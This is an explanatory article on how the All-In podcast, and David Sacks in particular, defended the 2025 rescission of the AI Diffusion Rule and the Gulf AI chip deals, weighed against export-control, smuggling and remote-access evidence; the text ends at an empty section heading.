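# The All-In Podcast on Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf Chip Deals of 2025

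## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what changed in May 2025?

All-In is a weekly American podcast about technology, business and politics. Four friends who made their money in technology started it in 2020: Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor and former Facebook executive; Jason Calacanis, an entrepreneur and early-stage investor; David Friedberg, who founded a farm-data company and sold it to Monsanto; and David Sacks, a former chief operating officer of PayPal who later co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures.

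In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump chose Sacks as his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks took the job as a part-time "special government employee", which let him stay at his firm, and he kept appearing on the podcast. In May 2025, the administration dropped the Biden administration's main rule on AI chip exports and, in the same week, announced large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Sacks had helped negotiate those deals, and he defended them on the podcast.

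### Why AI chips need an export licence

Training an advanced AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The US government uses this position to control who can get them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. To export a controlled chip, the seller must get a licence, which permits shipment to a named buyer, often with conditions.

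The reasons are military. BIS argued in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its most recent chip rule, that computing power on this scale can train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Nobody can tell from a chip what its owner will train on it, so BIS sorts chips by performance and buyers by their location and the location of their parent company's headquarters.

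The controls began in October 2022 and were aimed at China. A year later BIS extended them to many more countries, partly to close loopholes in the first version, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in three of BIS's lettered groups, unless the country also belonged to a group of close allies. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and it included both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Gulf's need for AI chip licences therefore dates from 2023 and comes from the missile technology list, not from the Diffusion Rule.

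### How the Diffusion Rule worked

BIS published the rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Its two stated aims, which conflict somewhat, were to keep advanced AI away from adversaries and to let the technology spread to everyone else under secure conditions. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to varying degrees depending on the destination.

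The law firm Steptoe summarised the rule's restrictions as three tiers. The top tier covered 19 low-risk destinations, including the United States, where exports were generally unrestricted. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, names Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among them. The bottom tier covered about 25 embargoed destinations, most notably China, to which exports were effectively prohibited. The middle tier covered every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, and BIS would approve exports to these countries up to a limit.

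BIS measured the limit in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The rule allowed each middle-tier country a total of 790 million for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its allowance.

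There were ways to buy outside the national quota:

- Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, needed no licence and did not count against it.
- A company based in the top tier, such as Microsoft, could apply once for a "universal" approval and then build data centres abroad. It had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
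- A company based in the middle tier could apply for a "national" approval. If it met the security standards, it could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.

The second route mattered most for the Gulf. It would have let American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, build there on a considerable scale, but the 7% ceiling would have stopped any of them from moving most of its computing to Abu Dhabi.

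The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The control applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Developers who published their weights could continue to do so.

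According to Steptoe, several prominent American technology firms complained that the rule held back US business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Foreign governments also objected. The rule added a quota for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which already needed licences. It imposed a new licence requirement on countries such as Switzerland and Poland, and publicly ranked them below their neighbours.

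### The rescission

The rule took effect in January, but BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with paperwork, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule later.

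The announcement was not a general loosening. On the same day BIS issued three pieces of guidance, all directed at China, which Steptoe described in detail:

- The first dealt with advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. BIS presumed that the makers of the listed chips had broken US export controls in designing or producing them, so a company anywhere in the world that used one risked a penalty.
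- The second concerned American chips used to train AI models for companies based in China. If a seller knew that a data centre would do this, and the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, the sale could need a licence.
- The third listed eleven warning signs of diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country barred from having them, along with checks that sellers should make on new customers.

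Steptoe judged at the time that the administration had changed its strategy on AI exports without retreating from export controls in general. Later events support that judgment.

### What the rescission left in place

The rescission in May 2025 removed the prospect of quotas on American chips for the Gulf, but it left in place a licence requirement from 2023 that predated the Diffusion Rule. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) reports that "the chips did not flow" even then, because the government still had to approve every sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and approvals came slowly. The deals that Trump announced in the Gulf were promises about licences that BIS had yet to grant.

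BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not repealed it. The Commerce Department said it was "initiating" a rescission in a PDF dated 12 May, but "announcing" one on its web page of 13 May. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noticed the discrepancy a year later. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion.

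For most exporters this made little practical difference, but it left the status of one older requirement unclear. Companies with a parent in China already needed a licence for advanced chips wherever in the world they operated, and BIS had folded that requirement into the Diffusion Rule's new worldwide one. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, companies could reasonably ask whether the older one had lapsed too. BIS said a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had not.

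The worldwide requirement was still in the regulations as late as July 2026. BIS acknowledged this in a Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which exempted the Emirati government and a list of approved companies from chip licensing. BIS said in the notice that it was enforcing the requirement only for the country groups covered since 2023 and for companies whose headquarters or parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

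BIS sent a draft of the promised replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, as part of the rule on remote access, which means using chips over the internet without possessing them. The new rule restricts data centres that sell large amounts of remote access to Chinese companies.

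BIS removed only part of the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS removed the model-weight control and several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. It also restored the older country-based licence requirement and added five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This is the closest thing to a replacement so far, though it has no worldwide tiers or national quotas.

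### The deals as announced

Trump was in Riyadh on 13 May 2025 and in Abu Dhabi two days later. The figures reported during the trip and the following week differ considerably in authority, because some came from the US government, others from companies with a commercial interest, and the best-known one from unnamed sources.

| What was announced or reported | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|
| A data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity | US Commerce Department, 15 May (official) |
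| Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of that campus for OpenAI, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | OpenAI, G42 and partners, 22 May (company announcement) |
| 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year for the UAE, of which 100,000 for G42 | Reuters, 14 May, citing unnamed sources (press report) |
| 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Humain in a first phase, and several hundred thousand over five years | Nvidia and Humain, 13 May (company announcement) |
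| A further 500 megawatts of computing for Humain with the chipmaker AMD, at a cost of up to $10 billion | AMD and Humain, 13 May (company announcement) |

G42, the state-backed Abu Dhabi company leading construction of the campus, had worried US officials for years because of its past links to Huawei. The Saudi crown prince launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, the day before its Nvidia deal. Humain's plans later grew, and Just Security cites a company press release that mentions 600,000 chips over three years.

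The official announcement of the campus gave its size in electrical power but did not include a number of chips. The 500,000 chips a year that commentators and critics argued over was never a published term of the agreement. Reuters described it as part of a preliminary understanding that would run until at least 2027, with one fifth of the chips going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The UAE also committed to matching its new data centres with investment in American ones.

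The press report of 500,000 chips a year is at least consistent with the official plan for a five-gigawatt campus. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell processors, Nvidia's 2025 generation, fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the whole campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, which would take three and a half years to supply. Humain's first 18,000 chips would need only about 50 megawatts, the capacity of a modest data centre by 2025 standards.

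On the reported terms, G42 stood to get at least twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it under the most favourable reading, and many times the quota that applied if BIS refused it approval. At 100,000 chips a year, it would have received 300,000 by the end of 2027, close to the 320,000 that the rule offered an approved company from the middle tier. But the rule counted in H100s, and by BIS's measure a Blackwell chip is worth more than two of them. G42's share is a fairer basis for comparison than the full 500,000 chips a year, because the American companies' share could have gone through their own approvals, up to the 7% ceiling, instead of counting against the national quota of 50,000 over three years.

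## What case did Sacks and his co-hosts make for the deals?

Sacks began making the case in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule. He told an investment forum that the rule had "literally restricted" the spread of American technology worldwide, Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. He said the rule grew out of a policy of keeping advanced chips from "countries of concern", which was never meant to target friends such as Saudi Arabia. According to the same report, the technology industry was already arguing that countries unable to get American chips would buy Chinese ones. Sacks developed that claim into a full argument on All-In over the next few weeks.

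### The first episode, without Sacks

Sacks missed All-In's *Trump's Big Week*, the mid-May episode that covered the trip. The guest was Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator and podcast host.

Palihapitiya began with Groq, a chip company he had helped start ten years earlier (unrelated to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot). Groq had just announced a Saudi deal, which he thought was worth $1.7 billion. Its chips are for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. He said Groq was building "enormous data centers" in Saudi Arabia and was the only inference company in the world with a US export licence to do so. Listeners therefore knew that he stood to gain from the policy he was about to praise. If he was right about the licence, the licensing system had also let at least one company sell to Saudi Arabia. Nobody mentioned this a week later, when Sacks described the system as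 a blanket over the whole region.

Palihapitiya argued that Trump's trip had reversed years of Chinese influence-building. By his estimate, China had invested about $200 billion in Saudi Arabia and Qatar over fifteen years, while the Gulf states had promised the United States $2 trillion in a single week. He took this as proof that they were "100% aligned" with America. But he was comparing money already invested with money promised, and governments often announce more than they spend. He also said that half the world's population lives within a thousand miles of Saudi Arabia, which would make it an ideal place to serve AI models from. Half is far too high, since all of China and most of India are more than a thousand miles away.

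Shapiro was the most sceptical speaker on the episode, though not about chips. He called the cooperation on AI "really, really good" and thought that business ties would draw Saudi Arabia and the UAE away from China. He wanted "strings attached" to US dealings with Qatar, because of its funding of Hamas, and to the lifting of sanctions on Syria. He also described a wider split among Republicans who favour deal-making abroad. Some, including himself, wanted more from these countries than their money, while others were content as long as the deals went ahead.

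Friedberg liked Trump's Riyadh speech for showing respect to the Gulf states without judging how they govern themselves. He also pointed out that many people in and around the White House had connections to funds that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in.

### "AI diplomacy"

Sacks returned to All-In for the episode *Bond crisis looming?*, released on 24 May, and spent about fifteen minutes on what he called "AI diplomacy". He had visited the Gulf for the first time, arriving before the president to look around. He found young, Western-educated leaders, a great deal of capital and serious ambitions in AI.

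In this segment, Sacks blamed the licensing controls of October 2023 for keeping the Gulf states in a "holding pattern", and did not mention the Diffusion Rule by name. Rescinding the rule left those controls in force, as the law firm O'Melveny pointed out at the time. Sacks said that a new framework, an "AI acceleration partnership", would replace the controls.

His argument runs in four steps:

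1. The Gulf states have the money and the will to build AI, and they will build it whatever Washington decides.
2. If they cannot buy American chips, they will buy Chinese technology, which in practice means Huawei's chips running models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.
3. Technology contests go to whoever has the largest ecosystem, meaning the most partners, applications and developers, and the winner's technology becomes the standard.
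4. The United States should therefore sell to almost everyone now, get other countries "hooked on our platforms", and secure their loyalty before China catches up. It should go on refusing its best chips to China itself.

This is the argument for exporting the "American AI stack", meaning US-made chips, cloud services, models and software sold abroad as a system for others to build on. Sacks thought people in Silicon Valley understood the argument instinctively, unlike people in Washington. He attributed the Biden policy to about half a dozen staffers, mostly lawyers, who had never worked in the technology industry. He said the real choice was whether the Gulf would be the "piggy bank" for American AI or for Chinese AI.

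He then described two terms of the framework. The Gulf states would have to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they invested in data centres at home. American cloud companies would own and operate at least 80% of the chips in the Gulf data centres.

The second term fits the press reports that G42 would get a fifth of the UAE's chips. The first is harder to value. If American companies pay for the chips they own, the Gulf states' spending, and therefore the sum they have to match, could be much less than the full cost of the campuses. Sacks gave no total. During the recording, Palihapitiya saw the news that OpenAI would build in Abu Dhabi with G42 and read out that G42 would match the investment dollar for dollar. Sacks corrected him on the size, saying OpenAI would be one tenant, taking one of the campus's five gigawatts.

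The 80% term also makes the deals look less like a break with the past than Sacks suggested. The deals mostly allowed American companies to build data centres abroad, which the Diffusion Rule would also have allowed, up to its 7% ceiling.

### Would the Gulf have bought Chinese chips?

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is also its weakest. Sacks conceded on air that China "still has some limitations" on how many chips it could make, but those limits were severe. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS in the same administration, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The UAE alone was reportedly due to get 500,000 American chips a year. Even if Huawei had exported every Ascend chip it made, it would have supplied at most two fifths of that number, and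 its chips were slower.

Sacks's one example of a country turning to Huawei was Malaysia, which had announced a data centre using Ascend chips and DeepSeek models. All-In (2025) linked in the episode's notes to an article calling it the region's first "sovereign full-stack AI infrastructure". Sacks said the Malaysians had walked the announcement back within days, and he thought they were afraid of trouble with the US government.

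BIS's 13 May warning about Huawei's Ascend chips applied to users in every country. Washington therefore had a way to keep Huawei out of foreign data centres besides selling those countries American chips, and it seems to have worked in the only case Sacks cited. His phrase "holding pattern" also suggests that restrictions on American chips had not driven the Gulf states to Huawei. By his account, they had waited through a year and a half of licence requirements and slow approvals.

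Developments in 2026 also do not suggest that Huawei had chips to spare. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed its remote-access rule of November 2026 at foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with "significant volumes" of computing power. If Chinese companies are looking abroad for American chips on that scale, Huawei is probably not meeting demand at home, let alone producing a surplus for export. The rule also put new restrictions on Malaysia, which Sacks had used eighteen months earlier as an example of how restrictions drive countries towards China. It exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements.

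The second step is stronger as a claim about the future. Huawei's output was growing from a low base, and customers choose suppliers for years at a time. A country that expects Washington to ration its supply of chips has a reason to help a rival supplier grow, even if that supplier can deliver little today. *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, from ORF America, offers some independent support for this. ORF America, a Washington think tank affiliated with the Observer Research Foundation in India, agreed with experts who had called the Diffusion Rule overly broad, too rigid and hard to enforce, and who had warned that it could push partners towards Chinese AI. India was in the rule's middle tier, so this worry came from the sort of buyer Sacks had in mind. But accepting this criticism of the rule doesn't require thinking that the Gulf deals were the right replacement.

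Huawei's shortage of chips also weakens Sacks's argument for selling before China could catch up. That argument is reasonable if the gap will close soon. But a buyer with no other large supplier has little bargaining power, so the United States could have asked for more in return, or delivered the chips in stages as each security condition was met. Sacks presented the decision as a choice between partnership and driving the Gulf "into the arms of China", but the Diffusion Rule was a third option that would have rationed chips to the region without refusing them.

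### Does selling chips create lock-in?

A customer is locked in when changing suppliers would cost more than staying. Sacks compared this to app stores, where developers write for the platform with the most users, users choose the platform with the most applications, and after a while leaving becomes impractical for everyone.

Something like this does happen with chips. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own programming tools, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes considerable engineering work. A data centre also needs networking, cooling and staff suited to its equipment. A buyer who has spent billions of dollars on one company's machines will be reluctant to switch.

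Switching models is much easier. An application usually sends text to a model and gets text back, so its developer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code and testing the result. Sacks's own example shows that a model isn't tied to one company's chips. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the models that made it famous, and Huawei then got them running on its own chips. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could standardise on American chips and still run these Chinese models.

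The third step therefore holds better for hardware than for the stack as a whole. Even for hardware, it holds only for a limited time, because new chip generations arrive quickly and owners can reconsider each time they replace their chips. Here the 80% term supports Sacks's argument better than the app-store comparison does, because if American companies own and run the machines, they decide which chips to buy next, and the Gulf state's preferences matter less.

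### The disagreement with Nvidia, and the one nobody pressed

Palihapitiya came closest to asking a hard question in the 24 May segment when he asked whether Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had just called export controls pointless. Sacks replied that Huang was "against all export controls" and that he himself would "split the baby". He wanted to keep the controls on China because its military could use the most powerful chips. He agreed with Huang about the rest of the world, where he thought undue restrictions would hand the market to China.

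Huang's view follows more directly from Sacks's premises. If the largest ecosystem wins, and if countries that cannot buy American chips turn to Huawei, then refusing to sell helps Huawei most in China, because the Chinese market is so large. Sacks could answer that the military danger outweighs the commercial loss, but he would then be conceding that security can matter more than market share, which is what critics of the Gulf deals were arguing about the Gulf. The two men soon disagreed less. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip with reduced performance, and Sacks defended the decision as a way to deny Huawei market share.

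His co-hosts did not press him on any of this. Calacanis asked what the critics were saying. Sacks began with Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley who wanted more data centres at home. He answered that the United States was building as many as it could and that the Gulf's would be in addition to those. When Sacks turned to the fear that chips would reach China, Calacanis called it "naive" before Sacks had finished answering. He later told Sacks that he was doing a "really patriotic thing". Palihapitiya said he had received three calls from "the powers that be", who told him how impressed they were with Sacks. He did not bring up Groq's Saudi contract again. Friedberg did not speak during the segment. Nobody asked how many chips Huawei could export, or what would happen if a Gulf state broke the terms.

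### A different account of the rule's motives

Sacks returned to the subject at the end of May in All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. This time he named the Diffusion Rule, which he saw as part of a plan for worldwide control of computing power. He attributed the plan to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. He linked the movement's main funder to the Biden officials who had worked on AI policy and to the AI company Anthropic, which had since hired some of those officials. He said these people feared the spread of AI itself and were now presenting themselves as China hawks because the Trump administration would not listen to their real views.

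He had given a different explanation in Riyadh less than three weeks earlier, when he traced the rule to the policy of keeping chips from countries of concern. That explanation fits the evidence better, because the controls that the rule extended had been aimed at China since 2022, well before anyone had reason to impress the Trump administration. Some of the rule's supporters may well have had other worries too, but their motives don't show whether the rule would have slowed China or driven the Gulf towards it.

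Sacks also overstated how strict the Biden policy was. He said the Gulf states had been told "you can't have the chips, you can't build data centers", but the 2023 controls required licences and the Diffusion Rule set quotas. He was more careful about the underlying risks. He accepted that AI might escape human control, but thought this much less likely than China winning the AI race, which he gave perhaps a 30% chance. Calacanis summed up Sacks's position approvingly, and again none of the co-hosts challenged his account of the Gulf policy.

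### From the podcast to an export programme

Two months later, the argument had become government policy. On 23 July 2025, the administration presented its AI Action Plan at a Washington event that All-In co-hosted with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks shared the stage with his co-hosts, and that the hosts interviewed Vice President JD Vance, Huang and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

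On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme, and the department launched it on the final day, 21 October. The law firm Baker Botts summarised the aims as advancing American leadership in AI and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries, which is close to what Sacks had said in May.

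The programme asks companies to form consortia and offer a complete package of chips, data, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs it, took proposals from April to June 2026. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said the aim was for the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". Companies sent in 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

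While applications were still open, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They wanted the government to use it as economic statecraft. Their objection also applies to Sacks's argument. If foreign buyers already prefer American technology, promoting it wins few customers away from China, and the government should save its support for buyers who might choose Huawei.

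In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose a first group of 33 consortia. By then the administration had begun to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the programme had become the American SI Exports Program. Stan (2026) explained in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American trade diplomats will show governments and other buyers abroad a "menu" of the consortia's packages. A chosen package gets faster review under the export controls and priority referral for federal financing. A consortium still has to find a buyer and get an export licence where the rules require one.

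The details also show how loosely the parts of the "stack" can be linked in practice. Salesforce, a business software company, offers a package that runs on its own models and on other companies' models, so its customers are not tied to one model. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack. That may help them sell more, but it reduces the lock-in that Sacks had promised.

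Large chip deals with Gulf governments continued outside the menu. In the same month, the Commerce Department (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Partnership" that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar. Shapiro had wanted conditions placed on Qatar.

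## Could the chips end up serving China, and what else did critics fear?

Critics of the Gulf deals worried most that China would end up using the chips. Sacks raised this in the 24 May episode of All-In and called it a "totally fake concern". He said the Gulf states earn so much from oil and gas that they have no need to smuggle chips. Calacanis added that they want the chips for themselves. Sacks also thought smuggling would be hard to hide. Nvidia's main data-centre product is a rack, a cabinet eight feet tall that weighs 3,600 pounds and holds 72 chips. An inspector can visit a data centre and count the racks.

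Some critics also feared that China would learn to make the chips by studying them. Sacks answered that China already had at least one of everything in a data centre. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and nobody can work them out from the finished product.

He was right about chips, but a data centre also holds model weights. If an American company runs its best closed model in Abu Dhabi, the data centre there will hold weights that China has not seen. Just Security warned in August 2026 that weights in the UAE might become harder to protect, because the US government had given up some of its legal authority there.

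### Smuggled chips

Smugglers get large numbers of AI chips into China. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the successful shipments.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers sold through a company in Southeast Asia, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent large quantities on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025, around the time Sacks told an audience in Riyadh that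 diversion was easy to prevent.

The case bears directly on his remedy. Prosecutors say the group set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's inspectors, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. This deception would be harder in a working data centre, where an inspector can ask to see the machines run.

Other cases follow a similar route. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes chips allegedly bound for China through Thailand. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) found that four US cases filed in the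 year to October 2026 all ran through Southeast Asia.

None of these cases involves a Gulf data centre. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026, four are in Southeast Asia and none is in the Gulf. Both facts count somewhat in Sacks's favour. But there had been little to divert, since only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by July 2026. Sacks's point about oil wealth applies to governments, whereas the people charged in these cases were mostly employees and middlemen out for their own profit.

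### What a rack count can show

Washington later approved 35,000 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain. At 72 chips a rack, each allotment would fill about 486 racks. The 500,000 chips a year in the press reports would fill about 6,944. Sacks was right that counting is feasible, since one person could count 486 racks in a morning and a small team could count 6,944 in a few days.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was alarmed that an official might think checking the racks was enough. His essay appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, with notes by its founder, Jordan Schneider. A rack weighs nearly two tons, but the chips inside are light, so an inspector would have to check the contents of each rack too. Schneider doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the staff. A former head of the bureau had told him in 2022 that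 only two people did its site inspections in China, and its budget had barely grown since.

On 15 May 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced a technical alternative, the Chip Security Act, warning that advanced chips could fall into the hands of adversaries. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, the bill would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips, and would make chipmakers report any diversion. A chip's rough location can be worked out from how quickly it responds to a server at a known place, so the checks could run all year instead of only when an inspector visits, though they would not reveal who was using the chip.

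### Renting chips instead of moving them

Mowshowitz thought China was far more likely to benefit through remote access than through smuggling. A Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi, send its data and training program over the internet, and download the finished weights a few weeks later. It could then run the model in China, and an inspector checking the Abu Dhabi site would find no chips missing.

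Sacks did not mention this possibility on the podcast. His reply to critics on X, which ChinaTalk quotes, also dealt only with moving hardware. He proposed a security agreement, a "trust but verify" approach and an auditor to count racks. But according to a May 2025 Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, the UAE accord did bar remote access by Chinese AI companies, and a working group of American and Emirati officials was to settle the details.

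BIS can enforce such a bar through export licences, by making a sale conditional on the data centre identifying its customers and their parent companies, turning some of them away, and reporting to Washington. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, wanted to stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work on exported chips. They did not want to shut Chinese customers out altogether, because they saw an advantage in keeping Chinese companies dependent on foreign cloud services. AI chips need replacing after three to five years, so Washington can punish a breach by refusing to license the next order.

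These conditions last only as long as the licence requirement does. Just Security pointed out that the limits on Chinese remote access, which were terms of the licences, lapsed when BIS exempted the Emirati government and G42 from chip licensing in July 2026. The exemption requires G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to become American companies by 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42 maintained the change would strengthen AI security and that its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence to receive chips in the UAE, but renting computing time does not involve receiving chips.

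The remote-access rule of November 2026 closed much of this gap. It requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, or at most five racks of Blackwell chips, so a campus with thousands of racks could exceed it by serving a single Chinese customer. The rule counts linked data centres together and covers later changes of use. But it depends on what the seller knows, and a customer may conceal who owns it.

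### G42 and China

These safeguards all rely partly on the company running the data centre. G42 had done business with Huawei and used Chinese telecommunications equipment. After the House China committee raised the company's links to China in January 2024, G42 denied any connection to the country's government or military. It also agreed to divest from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in April 2024.

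The Wall Street Journal later reported that the CIA had played a part in this. The agency sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the United States could trust G42, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. He looked into G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the company's past dealings with Chinese technology and surveillance companies. Over time he became the one who told Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed. G42 replaced Chinese equipment and accepted security rules, and Microsoft's president joined its board.

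This helps Sacks's case in one way, because G42, the company he was dealing with in 2025, had already given up a lot. But it had done so while Washington was restricting its access to chips. G42 dropped Huawei to get American technology, whereas Sacks said refusal would have the opposite effect.

Just Security reports that the State Department hinted at continuing concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and that members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's wider relationship with China. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent had built data centres and telecoms networks elsewhere in the Gulf, and existing Chinese infrastructure was still running in June 2026, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states would always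 be "hedging their bets".

### The split inside the administration

Some of Sacks's colleagues tried to slow the deals down. Bloomberg based its account on nearly a dozen anonymous sources who described internal discussions. Sacks did not respond to its request for comment, so his critics may have shaped the story. According to these people, senior officials thought the ban on Chinese access was too general and wanted legally binding terms before anyone announced a deal. Some also asked why so many chips should go abroad when Vice President Vance had promised in February that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States.

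Two of the disputes were about Sacks himself. Before Trump's trip, he reportedly told Emirati officials that he was open to a factory in the UAE run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. China hawks thought this was dangerous because of the UAE's ties to Beijing and because alliances can change. Sacks's own argument on the podcast partly supports them. If China cannot copy the manufacturing process from a finished chip, a chip factory in the Gulf is much more sensitive than a data centre.

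The other dispute began when Saudi officials suggested putting American chips in buildings that contained Huawei hardware, though not Huawei's AI chips. The US delegation immediately refused. Sacks later suggested that it at least evaluate the idea. Some colleagues thought he was proposing a technical review of the security risk, while others thought he didn't understand why anyone would object. Neither idea made it into the accords, although separate talks about a TSMC plant were continuing when Bloomberg published its story.

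Sacks said on All-In that he did not understand how opponents of the deals could "call themselves China hawks". On X he argued that the only question was whether China wished it had made the deals itself, and that it obviously did. Mowshowitz replied that Sacks was asking who sells the chips, while the hawks were asking who gets to use them. Sacks would therefore count a G42 data centre full of Nvidia chips as an American success, while the hawks would see it as computing power that the United States has handed to someone else. Mowshowitz also doubted that China could have made the same deal, since it had few chips to offer.

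### Building abroad instead of at home

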